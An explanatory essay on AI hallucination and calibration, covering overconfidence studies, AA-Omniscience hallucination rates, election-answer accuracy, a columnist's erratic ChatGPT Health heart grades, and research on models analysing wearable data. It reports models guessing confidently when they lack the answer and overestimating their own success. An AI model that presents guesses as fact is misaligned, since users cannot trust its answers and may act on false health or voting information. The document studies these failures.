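The paper supports its remedy with proofs and a survey of benchmarks, but reports no experiment in which different scoring made a model guess less. Its framework is also crude, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because it treats all errors alike. A biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely false, and a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but that depends on the user and the task.

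Sometimes the user wants a guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, makes an exception for work such as coding new features, where an attempt that might fail is still useful. The exception doesn't cover a chatbot that grades someone's heart health when it should decline.

A more basic weakness of the threshold rule is that it depends on accurate estimates of confidence. Suppose a model estimates its chance of being right at 80% when the true chance is 60%. With a threshold of 75%, it will answer and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

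### Models' predictions of their own success

Such overconfidence is common. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut gave models 1,140 short programming tasks and asked for the probability of success before any attempt. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, although Claude models improved as they became more capable.

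The second experiment added a cost for failure. A model received nine job offers in a row, each for a programming task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. Accepting every job or declining every job would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn an average of $4.50 over the nine offers. The results of earlier jobs stayed in the conversation, so a model could in principle learn from them.

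GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It turned down more of the doubtful offers, although its ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones, which it already had to some extent, had not improved. Even after failing about half of its jobs, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. The models' decisions were roughly rational given these predictions, so it was mainly the predictions that cost them money.

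In the third experiment, models worked on 499 software repairs with up to 70 tool calls each, and gave a new estimate after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as the work went on, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

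These results are for older models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first two experiments ran with reasoning switched off so that a model could not solve the task before giving its estimate. The experiments had no human comparison group, but Barkan and colleagues cite a study of trivia and drawings in which models predicted their own performance about as well as people did, or better. Even so, users tend to overestimate a chatbot's accuracy.

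The second experiment raises a doubt about the threshold rule, because it suggests that telling a model about its failures may not be enough. Training with the penalty might work better, because the model would lose points for each overconfident answer and the training would adjust its weights accordingly.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which consists of hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One question asks what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". Models answer without search or other tools. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces the prompt, which tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

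The firm's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate like this:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

A rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time. It does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false, because the calculation leaves out right answers. A model that got 98 questions right and 2 wrong would have a rate of 100%.

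Artificial Analysis published the rates for OpenAI's models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the rate for Claude in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The results page lists the other two rates.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% |
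| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The different effort labels don't put Argon at a disadvantage, since "high" is its top setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and neither gives partial answers. One guesses at Astra's rate and the other at Argon's.

| | Right | False | Abstentions | Score with no penalty | Score with a 1-point penalty |
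|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at Astra's rate | 60 | 24 | 16 | 60 | 36 |
| Guesses at Argon's rate | 60 | 2 | 38 | 60 | 58 |

Of the first model's 84 answers, 24 were false, compared with 2 of the second model's 62. The false answers would probably sound much like the rest to a user. An ordinary accuracy table would show a tie because both models gave 60 correct answers.

Real models differ in accuracy too. The results page gives Carbon a net score of 54 and Opus 48, where the net score is right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. Combined with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon gives about 59 right answers and 5 false ones, while Opus gives about 65 right and 17 false. Someone who checks every answer might well prefer Opus for its extra right answers, despite the extra false ones.

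Argon's 4% hallucination rate is less impressive than it looks, because Argon must get fewer than half of the questions right. Its net score isn't among the top three on the page, and the third-best is 46. A model that abstained every time would have a hallucination rate of 0% and be useless. The net score avoids this problem by also counting right answers. But its one-point penalty corresponds to t = 0.5 in the threshold formula, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong, which is too low a bar for questions about drug doses.

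Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that some models with strong overall scores had high hallucination rates. Astra is a recent example, second only to Claude Fable 5.2 on factual accuracy in this test. Three of the four people who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* worked at OpenAI, and a year later the company's best model still guesses more than half the time when it lacks the answer.

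Google's models have changed much more. In late 2025, The Decoder reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 81% for GPT-5.1 at high effort. The questions have since changed, so those figures aren't strictly comparable with newer ones. But even before the change, Artificial Analysis attributed part of Argon's improvement over earlier Gemini models to fewer hallucinations. This supports the view that language models don't have to guess.

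Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index while guessing far less than its rivals, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that mainstream tests would drown out any progress. However, the index had itself moved towards the remedy. Its October revision based 10% of the total score on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% on avoiding hallucinations (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

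### Seven products and questions about voting

Chatbots often search the web before they answer, so a test of a model's memory doesn't show how often the finished product is wrong. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The firm Dewey Digital took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races and voting rules.

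*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were inaccurate or outdated. A smaller share, 5.9%, could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

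Error rates varied widely around the average. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were inaccurate or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If the sample was spread evenly over the seven products, the other four were wrong only about 7% of the time. Gardner's announcement doesn't name the models, plans or settings behind the products, so the Claude result can't be attributed to a particular model.

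The ranking also differs from that on AA-Omniscience, where Claude Opus 5.5 guesses somewhat less than GPT-6.2 Astra. The two tests probably used different models, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after the October sample. They also measure different things. A chatbot that repeats last year's registration deadline from an official-looking page is not guessing in Kalai's sense, and a penalty for guesses might not prevent this error. Search can reduce hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search doesn't settle the question.

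ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports a separate test in September, in which 12% of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate or outdated, close to Gardner's figure. Including incomplete or unclear answers, which made up more than half of the problems found, raises the total to 29%. ISD regards all of the inaccurate and outdated answers as potentially misleading, whereas Gardner counts only errors that could interfere with voting. ISD's examples include two answers from Meta's Muse Spark that put Election Day on 4 November, a day late. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI, also found incomplete and inconsistent answers, although accuracy was improving.

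There are drawbacks for voters too when a chatbot doesn't answer. They aren't given the wrong election date, but they still have to find the right one elsewhere. In Gardner's data, 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. When the Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish.

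## ChatGPT Health grades ten years of Apple Watch data

In January 2026, ChatGPT graded the heart health of Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post. He had no official page to check the grade against, as a voter has for a registration deadline, so he asked his doctor. His column also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

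OpenAI had announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January. It was then a separate space inside ChatGPT where people could connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI invited people to join a waitlist. Fowler joined and gave ChatGPT access to 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements from his Apple Watch.

### From F to B on the same records

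Fowler first asked for recommendations and red flags. ChatGPT advised him to see his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate and praised his sleep and activity. He then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and got an F. When he objected, ChatGPT apologised for the harsh tone, called the grade a blunt readout from device data alone, and offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. He connected them, asked for a grade from A to F for the past decade, and got a D.

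Later he asked again and got a C. Over further repeats, the grade ranged from F to B. Between conversations, ChatGPT lost track of his sex, age and some recent vital signs, and it sometimes left out blood tests it could access.

Those swings make the earlier rise from F to D hard to interpret. The medical records may have helped, but Fowler had also reworded his question, and a grade that varies between F and B on the same records can easily rise one letter by chance.

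Claude, which gained a similar health feature a few days after ChatGPT, gave Fowler a C. When he repeated the question, its grades ranged from C to B-minus. ChatGPT's grades varied more, but Fowler doesn't report how many times he asked either chatbot.

Fowler's doctor rejected the F, saying his patient's risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research who studies AI in medicine, called the analysis "baseless" and the randomness "totally unacceptable". He worried that such grades would frighten healthy people and reassure unhealthy ones. False reassurance is harder to catch, because an unhealthy man with a B is probably less likely to call his doctor than a healthy man with an F.

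### An estimate treated as a measurement

ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but it based much of its negative verdict on his VO2 max, the maximum amount of oxygen a body can use during exercise. A laboratory measures this by having someone exercise to their limit on a treadmill while wearing a mask that records their oxygen consumption. The watch only estimates it, using the heart's response to outdoor walks, runs and hikes, along with speed, age, sex, height and weight. Coffee, hot weather or a heavy bag can raise the heart rate and make the wearer look less fit.

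Fowler wrote that independent researchers had found that the VO2 max estimates were an average of 13% too low. The figure matches one in *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* (Lambe, O’Grady and colleagues, 2025), which compared watches with a laboratory test in 28 people. But the paper's 13.31% is the average size of the errors, whether too high or too low. The watches averaged 43.27 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute and the laboratory test averaged 49.35, so the average underestimate was about 12%.

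That slip hardly matters, but the variation between people does. The study's 95% range for an individual runs from about 18 units too low to 6 units too high. Most of the participants were also very fit, and the error seems to depend on fitness. *Assessing the Accuracy of Smartwatch-Based Estimation of Maximum Oxygen Uptake*, a study of 19 people wearing an older watch, found average errors of 10.7% for those in poor shape, 14.6% for those in good shape and 21.5% for those in excellent shape. Lambe and colleagues point out that the watch in that study tended to overestimate the fitness of the least fit people. Apple says that its fitness measures have been validated, and its own study did find a much smaller average error. Given the variation between people, adding 13% to Fowler's reading can't reliably correct it, and without a treadmill test he can't know whether it was too low at all.

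If a man's true VO2 max is 40 and his watch reads 13% low, an average error, it will show 34.8, which is 5.2 units too few. *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) found an average underestimate of 6.25 units and calculated that this could move a person by two to three bands in a standard reference table, where each band covers ten percentile points. On that scale, 5.2 units is roughly two bands, so a man who is fitter than 60% of his peers would appear fitter than only 40%. If a chatbot gave one letter to each fifth of the population, his grade would drop from a B to a C.

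The error also affects estimates of the risk of death. Lambe and colleagues cite research in which every additional 3.5 units of VO2 max goes with an 11% lower risk. The 5.2 units missing from the man's estimate are about 1.5 times that amount, so the watch would make his risk look about 19% higher than it should (1 ÷ 0.89^1.5 ≈ 1.19).

An average error therefore wouldn't explain an F for a fit man, though an error near the extreme of the range might. Large errors weren't rare in the Series 10 study, where the watch put 5 of the 35 people in the right band, 12 in a neighbouring one, and 18 at least two bands away.

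A watch that always read 13% low could still show whether its owner was getting fitter, but Lambe and colleagues knew of no independent test of whether the Apple Watch is that consistent. Apple introduced its VO2 max estimate in September 2017 and updated the algorithm in 2021, so any trend "over the last decade" would cover little more than eight years and include at least one change of method.

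### Noise, new watches and missing context

ChatGPT also gave a lot of weight to heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats. Topol considered it too fuzzy to be the main basis for a verdict. He explains in *ChatGPT, Claude Clash With Doctors Over Apple Health Data* (Ticong, 2026) that both this measure and VO2 max can vary widely with the device, its calibration and the circumstances, and that doctors rarely rely on either alone.

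Fowler found another problem when he asked for a chart of his heart rate over the decade. His resting heart rate jumped whenever he got a new watch. Apple told him that it keeps improving these measurements, which makes new readings better but harder to compare with old ones. Suppose an old watch shows 58 beats a minute and its replacement shows 62 for the same heart. Someone who remembers buying the new watch will suspect the device, but a chatbot that treats the readings as one continuous series will report that the wearer's heart rate has gone up. Fowler's column doesn't establish whether a change of watch caused the "notable increase" in ChatGPT's first answer, but that is an obvious possibility to rule out before worrying.

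Without his age and sex, ChatGPT could give a different grade even if every reading were exact, because a VO2 max means little without a comparison group. In the Series 10 study, the women's VO2 max averaged 48.7 in the laboratory and the men's 54.5. Yet 89% of the women ranked in the top fifth for fitness, compared with 53% of the men, because the reference table compares women with women. A model that no longer has a user's sex available has to use the wrong table, guess or leave out the comparison.

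A more basic omission was that ChatGPT sometimes ignored recent blood test results. It had Fowler's cholesterol and blood pressure, which are standard evidence about heart risk. His doctor wanted to look at his blood fats again and ordered a test that included lipoprotein(a), a fat-carrying particle linked to heart disease. Neither chatbot had suggested that test. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* asks whether it was necessary for a man at such low risk, or whether the doctor ordered it partly for reassurance. That doubt is reasonable, and not suggesting the test is weaker evidence against the chatbots than not using results they already had.

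### Why a letter grade is a bad question for this data

Fowler liked ChatGPT Health for plotting his watch data and for answering narrow questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children. The heart rate chart also let him spot the jumps that ChatGPT's analysis had treated as a health signal.

ChatGPT can use the data to answer the question about children. With the daily activity records and the children's dates of birth, it can compare Fowler's average activity before and after each birth. Fowler could check a few of the months himself. He would know what the numbers meant, though not why his activity changed, and a new watch could distort this comparison too.

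A grade for "cardiovascular health" has no agreed clinical meaning. To produce one, the model has to select measures, weight them, pick a group to compare the user with and set the cutoffs between letter grades. None of these choices is in the watch data. An invented set of component grades shows how much the overall grade depends on the weights alone.

| Measure | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| VO2 max estimate | D | 1 |
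| Heart-rate variability | D | 1 |
| Resting heart rate | C | 2 |
| Weight | B | 3 |
| Blood pressure | A | 4 |
| Cholesterol | A | 4 |

The three watch measures average 1.3 points, a D. The other three average 3.7, close to an A. All six together average 2.5, halfway between C and B. All three averages are correct and describe the same person. If the model sets the weights anew in each conversation, sampling variation can move the grade across most of the range from A to F.

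Topol also told Fowler that turning years of body data into a judgement about someone's future takes a dedicated model, one that accounts for noise in the measurements and links them to what later happened to people's health. A letter grade can't be treated as a prediction if nobody has compared it with later heart attacks.

Fowler's request pushed the chatbots towards a simple letter grade, and the longer version that MedCity News quotes also asked for component scores and an evaluation of his longevity. But many people would ask "How am I doing?" after uploading ten years of records, and he wondered why the chatbots didn't reply that they couldn't grade him. Both declined to estimate the age at which he might die, so they were able to abstain.

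### The companies' replies

OpenAI told Fowler that it could not reproduce the wild swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working to make the responses more stable before opening the product beyond the waitlist. Fowler doesn't report what data OpenAI used or how often it repeated the question, so it is hard to judge what its failure to reproduce the swings means. The explanation is still plausible, as the invented grades above suggest, although "slightly" seems to understate the difference between an F and a B.

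Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president for health products, said the waitlist let the company learn before a wider release, and that custom code helps ChatGPT Health organise personal health data and put it in context. Anthropic replied that chatbots' outputs inherently vary, that it has no separate version of Claude tuned for health, and that Claude can provide general context but no personalised clinical analysis. Both companies said their products weren't designed for clinical assessments and were meant to help with tasks such as preparing for a doctor's visit or planning workouts. Apple said it hadn't worked directly with either company on the products.

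### A daughter's medical records

At an event in San Francisco the day after the column appeared, Amy Gleason described a much better experience. Gleason has a nursing background and was acting head of the US DOGE Service and an adviser to the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. MedCity News reports that her daughter Morgan, 27, has juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels. Morgan had hoped to join a trial of CAR-T, a treatment that uses modified immune cells, which might have freed her from her other medicines. The trial excluded her because she also had ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease.

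Morgan uploaded her large medical file to ChatGPT Health and asked it to find another trial, but it returned the same one. According to Gleason, it answered that Morgan probably had a different, slower form of colitis that wouldn't exclude her from the trial. ChatGPT also found a note in an old tonsil biopsy that recommended checking for autoimmune disease. No one had noticed the note during the 15 months it took to diagnose her.

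Of the two findings, the note is easier to check, because anyone can open the biopsy report and see whether it is there. Morgan's doctors and the trial's doctors would have to determine which form of colitis she has, and the report doesn't include their answer. Even so, language models are well suited to searching a long text file for an overlooked sentence that may matter, and the reader can check the output against a document, which wasn't possible with Fowler's grade.

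Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, was on the same panel and brought up Fowler's experience. He called such tools useful but expected that patients would eventually have a product more specific to them than a general chatbot. Gleason thought people should use today's tools together with a healthcare provider.

### What one reporter's test can show

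Fowler's single case is enough to show that the version of ChatGPT Health he used that January could give an F to a man whose doctor considered him healthy, and could give him anything up to a B if he asked again. It also shows that the product didn't reliably use records it had access to.

Fowler's test can't show how often ChatGPT Health gives undeserved grades, because he used only his own records and asked a question with no correct answer. It also doesn't show that the grades are usually too harsh, since someone else might have received an undeserved A and not written a column about it. Part of the disagreement with his doctor may come from different meanings of "health". The doctor judged his risk of a heart attack, which can be low even in a man whose fitness, measured by VO2 max, is mediocre.

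Retellings have made the result sound worse than it was. MedCity News writes that Fowler got a different grade each time he uploaded the same information, but Fowler reported a range. A better test would repeat the same question about the same records perhaps fifty times, do this for many people, and have doctors assess the records without seeing the chatbot's answers. It would also include questions with known answers, to separate mistakes in reading the data from disagreements about what counts as healthy.

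### From the waitlist to general release

In January, OpenAI planned to open ChatGPT Health to all users on the web and iOS within weeks, but the general release came on 23 July and covered adults in the United States. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), free users got GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model for health questions. Fowler's grades therefore don't apply to the models most people used in the released product.

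The design had also changed. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the separate health space. With permission, ChatGPT can now draw on connected records in any conversation, such as when someone with a dietary restriction asks for a restaurant. Users can review the conditions and medicines on file and add missing details, which might prevent some of the forgetting that Fowler saw. OpenAI warns that the records may be out of date and still list a medicine the user has stopped taking.

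OpenAI had promised Fowler more stable responses before the wider release. In its July announcement, the company says physicians tested the product extensively with connected data, but it gives no results and no figure for how often repeated answers agree. It does report that GPT-5.5 Instant performed about as well as its frontier "Thinking" models of the time on its most challenging health evaluations, and that every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a set of difficult health tasks. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a paediatrician at OpenAI, says the company is now also evaluating how models handle questions from users with connected records.

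The day before the release, a former Florida pastor, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. Fierce Healthcare reports that he wants the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. His complaint concerns a blood clot in his lung in 2025, before ChatGPT Health existed, so the case isn't evidence about how the product reads connected data.

Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)* drew attention in the week of the release. Amanda Caswell, who was in perimenopause, the years leading up to menopause, had typed in her symptoms and was wrongly told she was pregnant. The answer could have been upsetting, but the mistake resembles an ordinary chatbot misjudging a description of symptoms. She had also logged in the week before the article appeared on 24 July, before the general release.

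In a later test, Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT Health for a week*, Elton Jones, 38, linked Apple Health and asked for a personal checklist of preventive care. The top suggestions included an annual check-up, strength training twice a week and fewer long periods of sitting. Jones was delighted with the advice, which was sensible but would suit almost any office worker of his age. He didn't ask a doctor to check it. He had told ChatGPT that his family had a history of diabetes and strokes but that he had no risk factors. The summary listed "you report no current risk factors" among his positives, even though a family history is itself a risk factor. Jones didn't ask for the same checklist twice, so his test doesn't show whether the answers had become more stable since January.

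Android users had to wait longer to connect their phones' health data. *ChatGPT could soon turn your Android health data into something* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported on 2 November that a connection was coming, and *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (Schwartz, 2026) confirmed its arrival on 24 November. The connection works through Health Connect, Google's system for sharing health data between apps. According to *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026), compatible devices include Garmin watches, Oura rings and WHOOP bands, and the US release also made health data available to Dots, an OpenAI assistant that offers reminders and suggestions unprompted.

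Measurement error varies between devices. *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements* found that Google's Pixel Watch 3 underestimated VO2 max by 0.53 units on average and put about 30% of wearers in the right fitness band. In another study, the Apple Watch Series 10 underestimated it by 6.25 units. The studies tested different people, so the comparison is rough, but someone who switched from the Apple watch to the Google one could see their VO2 max reading rise by more than five units with no change in fitness.

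## How language models analyse wearable data and medical records

Wearable data has to be sorted and checked before anyone can use it to answer a question. Suppose a woman uploads her watch data and asks whether her resting heart rate has gone up since she changed jobs in March. A careful analyst would separate the resting heart rate records from the steps, sleep and calories, then split them at the date she changed jobs. The analyst would also check whether she had changed devices, whether two devices had recorded the same nights, and whether all the sources used the same units.

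Gaps in wearable data can change a result without looking like errors. A man who averages 12,000 steps on the two days a week when he runs and 6,400 on the other five averages 8,000 a day overall. If he wears his watch every day one year and only on running days the next, his recorded average rises to 12,000, although his habits haven't changed.

After the calculation, the analyst has to judge whether the data can settle the question. Suppose the woman averaged 60 beats a minute before March and 62 after it, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 4. With 14 days of data on each side, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.5 beats (√(4²/14 + 4²/14)), so a rise of 2 could easily be chance. With 100 days on each side, the typical chance difference falls to about 0.6, and a rise of 2 is very unlikely to be chance. The formula understates the effect of chance because it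 treats the days as independent, when a cold can raise someone's heart rate for a week. Even a clear rise wouldn't show that the job caused it. If she asks whether 62 is healthy, the analyst also needs figures for people of her age and sex, preferably from a similar device.

### Where a general model goes wrong

In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues at Google (2026) tested several of these steps separately. They had Gemini 2, a general model, plan analyses for open-ended questions such as whether the user was getting fitter. A second language model graded the plans against experts' criteria, and its grades agreed well with those of ten data scientists. Gemini averaged 53.7%. It chose statistical tests well but scored only 5.3% on checking whether there was enough data to answer the question.

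The team then built an agent around the same model. The agent writes a detailed plan before turning it into code. Its average was 75.6%, and its score for checking the data rose to 66.5%. Its code passed 75.5% of the experts' tests on the first attempt, compared with 58.4% for plain Gemini. Much of the improvement came from making fewer data-handling mistakes, which usually ruin the whole analysis. Gemini 2 is an old model and newer ones write better code, but Heydari and colleagues report that the agent's design also helped models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

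Even a model that calculates perfectly makes mistakes when the data are faulty. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took clean tables and altered at most a tenth of the rows to include faults such as a missing value, a resting heart rate of 220 or an end time earlier than the start. When it could run code, OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question about the clean tables correctly, but its performance dropped by 59% on the faulty ones.

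Real files would probably cause fewer errors, because the researchers made sure that every fault changed the answer and asked for examples that leading models find difficult. o4-mini is also an old model. But it had shown that it could do the arithmetic, so its errors on the faulty tables came from failing to spot or repair the bad values.

### Sixty million tokens

Wearable data can also be too large for a model's context window. Fowler gave ChatGPT 6 million heartbeat measurements. If the time, label and value of each reading take 10 tokens in total, the measurements come to 60 million tokens. In mid-2026, the free ChatGPT plan had a window of 27,000 tokens, which would hold about one reading in 2,200. Even a window of a million tokens would hold one in 60. The table shows how much ten years of data must be reduced to fit.

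| What the model receives | Values | Tokens at 10 each | Share of a 27,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every heartbeat measurement | 6,000,000 | 60,000,000 | about 2,200 windows |
| Hourly averages of one measure | 87,600 | 876,000 | 32 windows |
| Daily averages of one measure | 3,650 | 36,500 | 1.4 windows |
| Monthly averages of one measure | 120 | 1,200 | 4% of a window |

Summaries make the data fit into a model's input, but they hide short events. If someone's heart beats 60 times a minute all day except for ten minutes at 150, the daily average is 60.6, almost the same as on a day without the spike. Adding the day's maximum would show the 150, but not whether the person was climbing stairs or sitting down. A summary can also hide errors in the underlying data. *TIMECAP* (Rosenblattl, Gurbanova and colleagues, 2026), a system that turns Apple Health data into written descriptions,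 excludes heart-rate entries of zero because they would lower the average. A model that receives only an average can't tell whether it includes such zeros.

Another option is retrieval, in which software searches the records for passages related to the question and puts only those in the prompt. This works well for a question such as "When was my last tetanus shot?", because the answer is in one place. It works poorly for questions about trends, which are spread over thousands of readings. The model also has no access to anything the search missed, so it may give a confident answer based on only some of the relevant notes.

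Code can process all 6 million readings and give the model only the result, which keeps most of the raw data out of the prompt. But the model may then miss odd readings unless the code checks for them. For example, a program that simply averages a column will include the resting heart rate of 220 without flagging it.

So far, charts help people more than they help models. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.2% to 36.6% when researchers gave it wearable data as plots instead of numbers, and to 34.1% when each plot showed several measures. Fowler, by contrast, spotted the jumps between his watches by looking at a chart.

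### A test on 200 people's records

Those chart results come from *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models on data from 200 real people. The researchers, from Meta and the South Korean university KAIST, had up to 500 days of records for each person, covering 16 daily measures such as steps, sleep and resting heart rate. The prompts also included the person's age and sex, blood results where relevant, and reference figures from a larger group for five of the measures.

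The test has 4,084 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, so guessing would score 10%. About two-thirds are data questions, which can be answered by calculating from the person's own readings, such as how often a measure left its usual range. The rest are health questions, which also require interpretation, such as how to describe someone's recent step count in a summary of metabolic health. A program worked out the right answers from the readings, using relationships that the researchers had found in published studies or in the larger group.

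| Model | Data questions | Health questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 67.8% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with Python | 72.9% | 68.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 66.3% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.0% | 63.5% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 53.5% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.6% | 31.7% | 19.6% |

Without Python, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the health questions than on the data questions. A chatbot with this weakness can give a sensible-sounding interpretation of a number it got wrong. Some of the health questions may be easier to guess from their wording. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, got nearly a third of them right despite barely beating chance on the data questions.

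Access to Python, a programming language, raised GPT-5.4's score on data questions by 28 points but its score on health questions by only 5. Changing the layout of the numbers made almost no difference. Running code therefore fixes many of the model's calculation errors but does little to improve how it interprets the results. The same model may calculate much less accurately in a chatbot that doesn't run code.

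A comparison by Lee and colleagues suggests that a model can sound personal while ignoring the person's data. They asked models how strongly two measures were linked. Some pairs, such as steps and calories burned in activity, are linked almost by definition. Others, such as resting heart rate and stress, may or may not be linked in a given person. Although the links were equally strong in both groups, GPT-5.4 was right about 63% of the obvious pairs and 15% of the others, apparently because it relied on what is usually true. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a gap of only 4 points, so not all models have this weakness. The comparison included just 29 questions about the less obvious pairs.

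Withholding all the wearable readings gave a more direct check. Claude's overall score fell from 60.2% to 17.3%, so the test does mostly measure use of the data. But on questions that depend on a person's longer history, such as those about unusual episodes, Claude scored 42.6% without the readings and 75.9% with them. More than half of its success on these questions might therefore come from guessing which answers are likely.

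WearableQA also skips two of the hardest steps. It supplies tidy daily values, so the models don't have to calculate them from a raw export. It also excludes cases in which the answer was undefined or ambiguous, so a model never has to recognise that the data can't settle the question. A chatbot could therefore do well on WearableQA and still give a healthy man's heart an F. The 14 models tested don't include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so the best score today may well be higher than 72.9%.

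### One agent that writes code and one model that learned from experts

Google has tried two different ways of adapting a general model to this work. *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, the Personal Health Insights Agent (PHIA), which gave Gemini Ultra 1.0 tools without changing the model itself. The model wrote a plan, ran Python code or a web search, read the result and planned the next step, repeating this until it had an answer.

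The researchers tested PHIA on 4,000 numerical questions, such as how many of the last seven days the user had walked more than 5,000 steps. PHIA answered 84% correctly. The same model got 74% when it wrote code in a single step, without a chance to revise. A version that received the data as a text table and couldn't use code got 22%, even though each user had only about a month of data. The loop also let PHIA recover from its own programming errors in 11.4% of cases.

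The questions came from templates, and the data belonged to four synthetic users modelled on real ones, so the 84% measures fairly simple calculations on well-organised tables. The abstract also states that PHIA could "accurately address" more than 83% of open-ended questions. This is too generous, because twelve raters familiar with wearable data had only scored 83% of the answers at least 3 out of 5, or "acceptable", and no health experts checked the advice.

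*Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* (Cosentino, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2024) describes PH-LLM, a version of Gemini Ultra 1.0 trained further on case studies about sleep and fitness. Each case contained up to 30 days of data from a real Fitbit or Pixel Watch user, including averages that software had already calculated. For most of the 857 cases, Gemini drafted the analysis and experts corrected it. For 100 cases kept for the final test, the experts wrote the analysis from scratch.

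Experts then rated the answers from 1 to 5, without grading cases they had written themselves. On sleep, the original Gemini averaged 4.51, PH-LLM 4.61 and the human experts 4.75, so the extra training closed about two-fifths of the small gap between Gemini and the experts. On fitness, the experts' answers weren't rated significantly better than either model's. The training also made little difference to exam results. PH-LLM answered 79% of sleep medicine questions correctly and Gemini 77%, and both got 88% on fitness. Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the work in Nature Medicine as *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching*.

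The 84% and the 4.61 aren't comparable, since PHIA had to calculate the numbers and PH-LLM mostly had to explain them. A product for someone with a raw export needs both abilities. Heydari and colleagues built an agent that combines a data analyst, a health expert and a coach, and compared it with a system based on PHIA. Health experts gave the new agent 72.8% for overall quality and the PHIA-based system 54.4%. The new agent was also slower, taking 205 seconds per response compared with 36.

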